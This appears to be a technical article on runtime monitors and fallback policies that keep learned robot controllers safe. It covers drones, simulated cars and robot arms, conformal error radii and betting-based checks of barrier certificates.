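Tests before use cannot cover every condition the system will meet, and some conditions change later, for example when tyres wear. While the system runs, a monitor can test the learned model at every step by comparing the model's predicted next state with the state the sensors measure. If the two states differ by more than the error bound, the monitor can restrict the policy or hand control to a fallback policy.

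### Shrinking the safe set during flight

*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) describes such a monitor for a quadrotor. At each state, a Gaussian process predicts the disturbance, meaning the part of the dynamics missing from the known equations, and gives an interval of two standard deviations either side of the prediction. The method uses these intervals to compute a safety value V. Where V is positive, a fallback policy can keep the quadrotor safe even if the disturbance always takes the worst value in its interval. The learning policy may do anything while V is positive, and the fallback takes over when V reaches zero.

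During flight, the controller subtracts the predicted acceleration from the measured one to find the actual disturbance. It then calculates a reliability margin, which is 1 in the middle of the interval, 0 at its edge and negative outside. For an interval from −1 to 1 m/s², a disturbance of 0.95 m/s² gives a margin of 0.05. When the margin falls to 0.1, the controller raises the lowest permitted V from zero to the current V. This confines the drone to states that are at least as safe as the present one, according to the model.

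In one test, the initial disturbance bound was far too narrow. Without the monitor, the drone hit the ground twice in a 60-second flight. With the monitor, the controller detected the mismatch immediately, steered the drone back to the state with the highest V and computed a new model from the data. The method's safety theorem did not apply because the margin was negative at the start. The comparison covers only one flight with each controller.

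In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) replaced the margin with a probability. Each measurement updates the Gaussian process, which gives the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies in the interval used to compute V. If this probability falls too low, the fallback takes over until the probability recovers. To test the method, they switched on a fan near the floor while a drone was flying. The drone repeatedly struck the ground without the monitor, but avoided the airflow when the monitor was running.

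### An error radius in latent space

Cao and Bansal apply the same idea to latent safety filters. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. Encode the new image and measure the distance e between the resulting latent state and the predicted one.
2. Choose a radius q that would have covered a share 1 − α_t of the errors so far.
3. Predict the next latent state and search within q of it for the lowest safety value V.
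4. If that value is at or below the threshold, replace the proposed action with the fallback's.

The share α_t changes according to adaptive conformal inference, a method that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data whose distribution changes over time:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η · (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit), α is the target share of misses, and η is a step size. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and η = 0.05. A miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the radius, and a hit raises α_t by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one error in five exceeds the radius.

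After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

( max(α, 1 − α) + η ) / (Tη)

which is 17/T for these settings. To see why, add up all the updates. The total change in α_t is η times T times the gap between α and the actual share of misses. But α_t can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. At or below 0 the radius becomes infinite, so the next step cannot be a miss and α_t rises again. At or above 1 every step counts as a miss, so α_t falls.

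The proof makes no assumption about the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the radius is large enough at any particular step. Over 1,000 steps, the bound allows up to 217 misses. If the car is close to an obstacle in only 20 of those steps, the radius could be too small in all 20. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

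According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), a suitably shrinking step size preserves the long-run guarantee for bounded scores, and the threshold settles at the correct value if the scores are independent draws from one distribution. But a monitor with a very small step size would adapt slowly to a sudden change.

Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, since a very large one would include latent states that no real scene produces. They set the cap by conformal calibration on held-out runs, which weakens the bound. In their simulated arm experiment, the share of misses over T steps is at most 30% plus 17/T with 95% probability, or 47% for 100 steps. This bound assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's interventions can violate this assumption.

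Even a radius that contains the true next latent state covers the model's error for only one step. V is still computed on the assumption that the learned dynamics are correct after that step.

### When an ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

Some monitors check for disagreement or inconsistency in the learned models instead of measuring the prediction error. UNISafe, the method in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025), uses an ensemble, a group of models that predict the same thing. It treats a latent state as unsafe if their predictions disagree by more than a calibrated threshold. ACoFi adjusts the filter's threshold when the learned safety value is inconsistent with its training target.

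Cao and Bansal compared these methods on a simulated car steering around obstacles. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs at normal speed, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, and was about the same inside the region as outside. The models had all learned the same speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the region, and that car crashed too. The latent prediction error rose sharply on entry, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

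*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar failure in simulated driving. The world model's predictions lost track of obstacles, and ensemble disagreement did not reveal it. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.52 as a signal for obstacles, where 0.5 is chance level. AUROC here is the probability that disagreement is higher in a randomly chosen case with an obstacle than in one without.

Ensemble disagreement can still help when a situation is unlike the training data. In Cao and Bansal's next simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, their method had the fewest failures. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled without finishing the task. Cao and Bansal's method had the highest success rate under these changes, and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the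 original latent filter, which does not adapt.

In a hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows how many failed throws each filter prevented.

| Condition | Cao and Bansal | UNISafe | ACoFi | Original filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
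| Familiar throws | Many | Many | Many | Many |
| Sudden jerk | Many | Many | Few | Few |
| Images delayed by 10 steps | Many | Half as many or fewer | Half as many or fewer | Half as many or fewer |
| Computing time per step | 39.6 ms | 17.4 ms | 17.2 ms | 18.1 ms |

Each condition had 20 failed throws, and with delayed images the method and the best alternative differed by at most ten throws. The arm also followed recorded actions until a filter intervened, so the test does not show whether the arm could have finished the task after that.

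A large prediction error alone does not show whether the fault is in the observations, as it was with the delay, or in the learned dynamics. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses the same kind of prediction error to reject readings from faulty sensors. On a slippery road, a controller that did this might discard the measurements that show the car is slipping.

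### Betting against a certificate

A single violation can refute an error bound that should hold at every state, but many certificates for random systems limit only an average, so one bad step does not refute them. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, therefore accumulate evidence over many steps.

The barrier function B is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. It must also not increase, on average, from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability that a run starting at x₀ ever becomes unsafe is at most B(x₀). Because B is learned from samples, the condition on the average may be false at some states, and a later change in the dynamics can break it.

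The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that B will rise. After each step, the gambler's wealth M becomes

M_{t+1} = M_t · ( 1 + b_t · (B(x_{t+1}) − B(x_t)) )

The monitor must set the bet b_t before it observes the next state. It sets b_t higher after B has recently risen and to zero after a net fall. If B is 0.02 and b_t is 25, a rise to 0.022 multiplies M by 1.05, and a fall to 0.018 multiplies it by 0.95.

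The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 units still has at most one unit on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole run, so the monitor can check M at every step. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated on 20 independent sets of data, would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

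Low false-alarm rates limit what the monitor can detect. M could become negative if b_t exceeded 1/B(x_t), so that is the largest bet permitted. With the largest bets, M grows by the same factor as B. If B starts at 0.02 and rises by 10% per step, M passes 20 after 32 steps, when B is 0.42. But if B starts at 0.1 and rises steadily to 1, M reaches only 10, and the system can become unsafe without an alarm. The certificate allows a 10% chance of this, so one such run is not enough to reject it at the 5% level.

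### How long detection takes

Cao and colleagues simulated a system with a valid certificate 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. From the worst starting state, 0.9% of runs raised a false alarm, well below the 5% limit.

One learned certificate was invalid from the start, but the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the alarm threshold. Stopping runs at the alarm reduced the share that became unsafe from 42.9% to 22.7%. In another test, a disturbance invalidated a certificate from step 100 onwards. About 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none became unsafe. An alarm therefore means that the proof of safety has failed, though the run may still stay safe.

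The monitor was also tested on a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The tests introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and the arm's brakes locked when the monitor raised an alarm. The table compares thresholds that change over the run.

| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
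|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 |
| Higher at the start | 10% | 65 of 180 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Lower at the start | 27% | 19 of 180 |

None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm under any threshold. With the lowest threshold, the median alarm came 52 steps (2.6 seconds) before the arm would have left the workspace, counting only exits preceded by an alarm. Most of the missed exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Under the weaker push, the monitor stopped 15 of 30 runs, although none of the 30 would have left the workspace.

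### States the system has not reached

All these monitors measure errors only in states the system has visited. If the test vehicle's wheels lock only above 50.1 km/h, every prediction at lower speeds may be correct, leaving the monitor no error to detect until the wheels lock. By then the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

To extend a check to the states ahead, engineers need a smoothness assumption again. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the disturbance is inside its interval now, it stays inside for at least

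Δt = s / ( (L_d + L_D) · C )

where s is the distance from the disturbance to the edge of the interval, L_d and L_D limit how fast the disturbance and the interval change with the state, and C is the fastest the state can change. Suppose the error in the vehicle's deceleration depends only on its position on the road, lies 0.5 m/s² inside a constant interval and changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre. The check then holds for the next 5 m, or 0.36 seconds at 50 km/h. Even at 8 m/s², the vehicle needs 12 m to stop.

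A Gaussian process uses correlation to extend an alarm from one place to others. Suppose it gives the deceleration error a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² everywhere. The safety calculation allows for errors of up to 0.98 m/s² in either direction, which is sufficient with 95% probability. The vehicle then measures an error of 1 m/s², without noise. At a place ahead where the error has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one, the probability that the allowance is sufficient falls to 64%. It falls to 87% if the correlation is 0.5 and is still 95% if the correlation is 0.1.

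The kernel's length scale therefore determines how far ahead the monitor can warn. A length scale that is too short delays the warning until the vehicle reaches the state it should warn about, while one that is too long lets good measurements create unjustified confidence in places the vehicle has never been.

### What the fallback has to guarantee

A late alarm is harmless if the fallback can still keep the system safe from every state it can reach during the delay before takeover. The fallback must be able to do this under the true dynamics, including whatever change caused the alarm.

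For the vehicle, the distance to the barrier must always be at least

v · D + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, D the longest delay before full braking begins and a the lowest deceleration the brakes can provide. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and sliding tyres that still provide 6 m/s², this is 23 m. In the earlier example, the policy starts braking with only 12.6 m left. An alarm during braking is then too late, because even an immediate stop on sliding tyres takes 16 m. A brief application of the brakes further back could reveal poor grip while there is still room.

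The fallback should also depend as little as possible on the model that the monitor has found to be wrong. Locking the robot arm's brakes requires only that the brakes hold and that a stationary arm is safe. Cao and Bansal's fallback depends more on the model, because it was trained inside that same world model. They also state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

Akametalu and colleagues prove that their fallback keeps a drone safe if, for some value between zero and the current V, the disturbance lies within its interval at every state where V has that value. The drone would have to cross those states to reach danger, and the fallback prevents it from crossing, even if the model is wrong everywhere else. But the drone may never have visited those states, so engineers cannot check the condition directly. Fisac and colleagues propose using the Gaussian process to estimate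 the probability that the condition holds, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at a time. Their flight tests therefore checked only the drone's current state.
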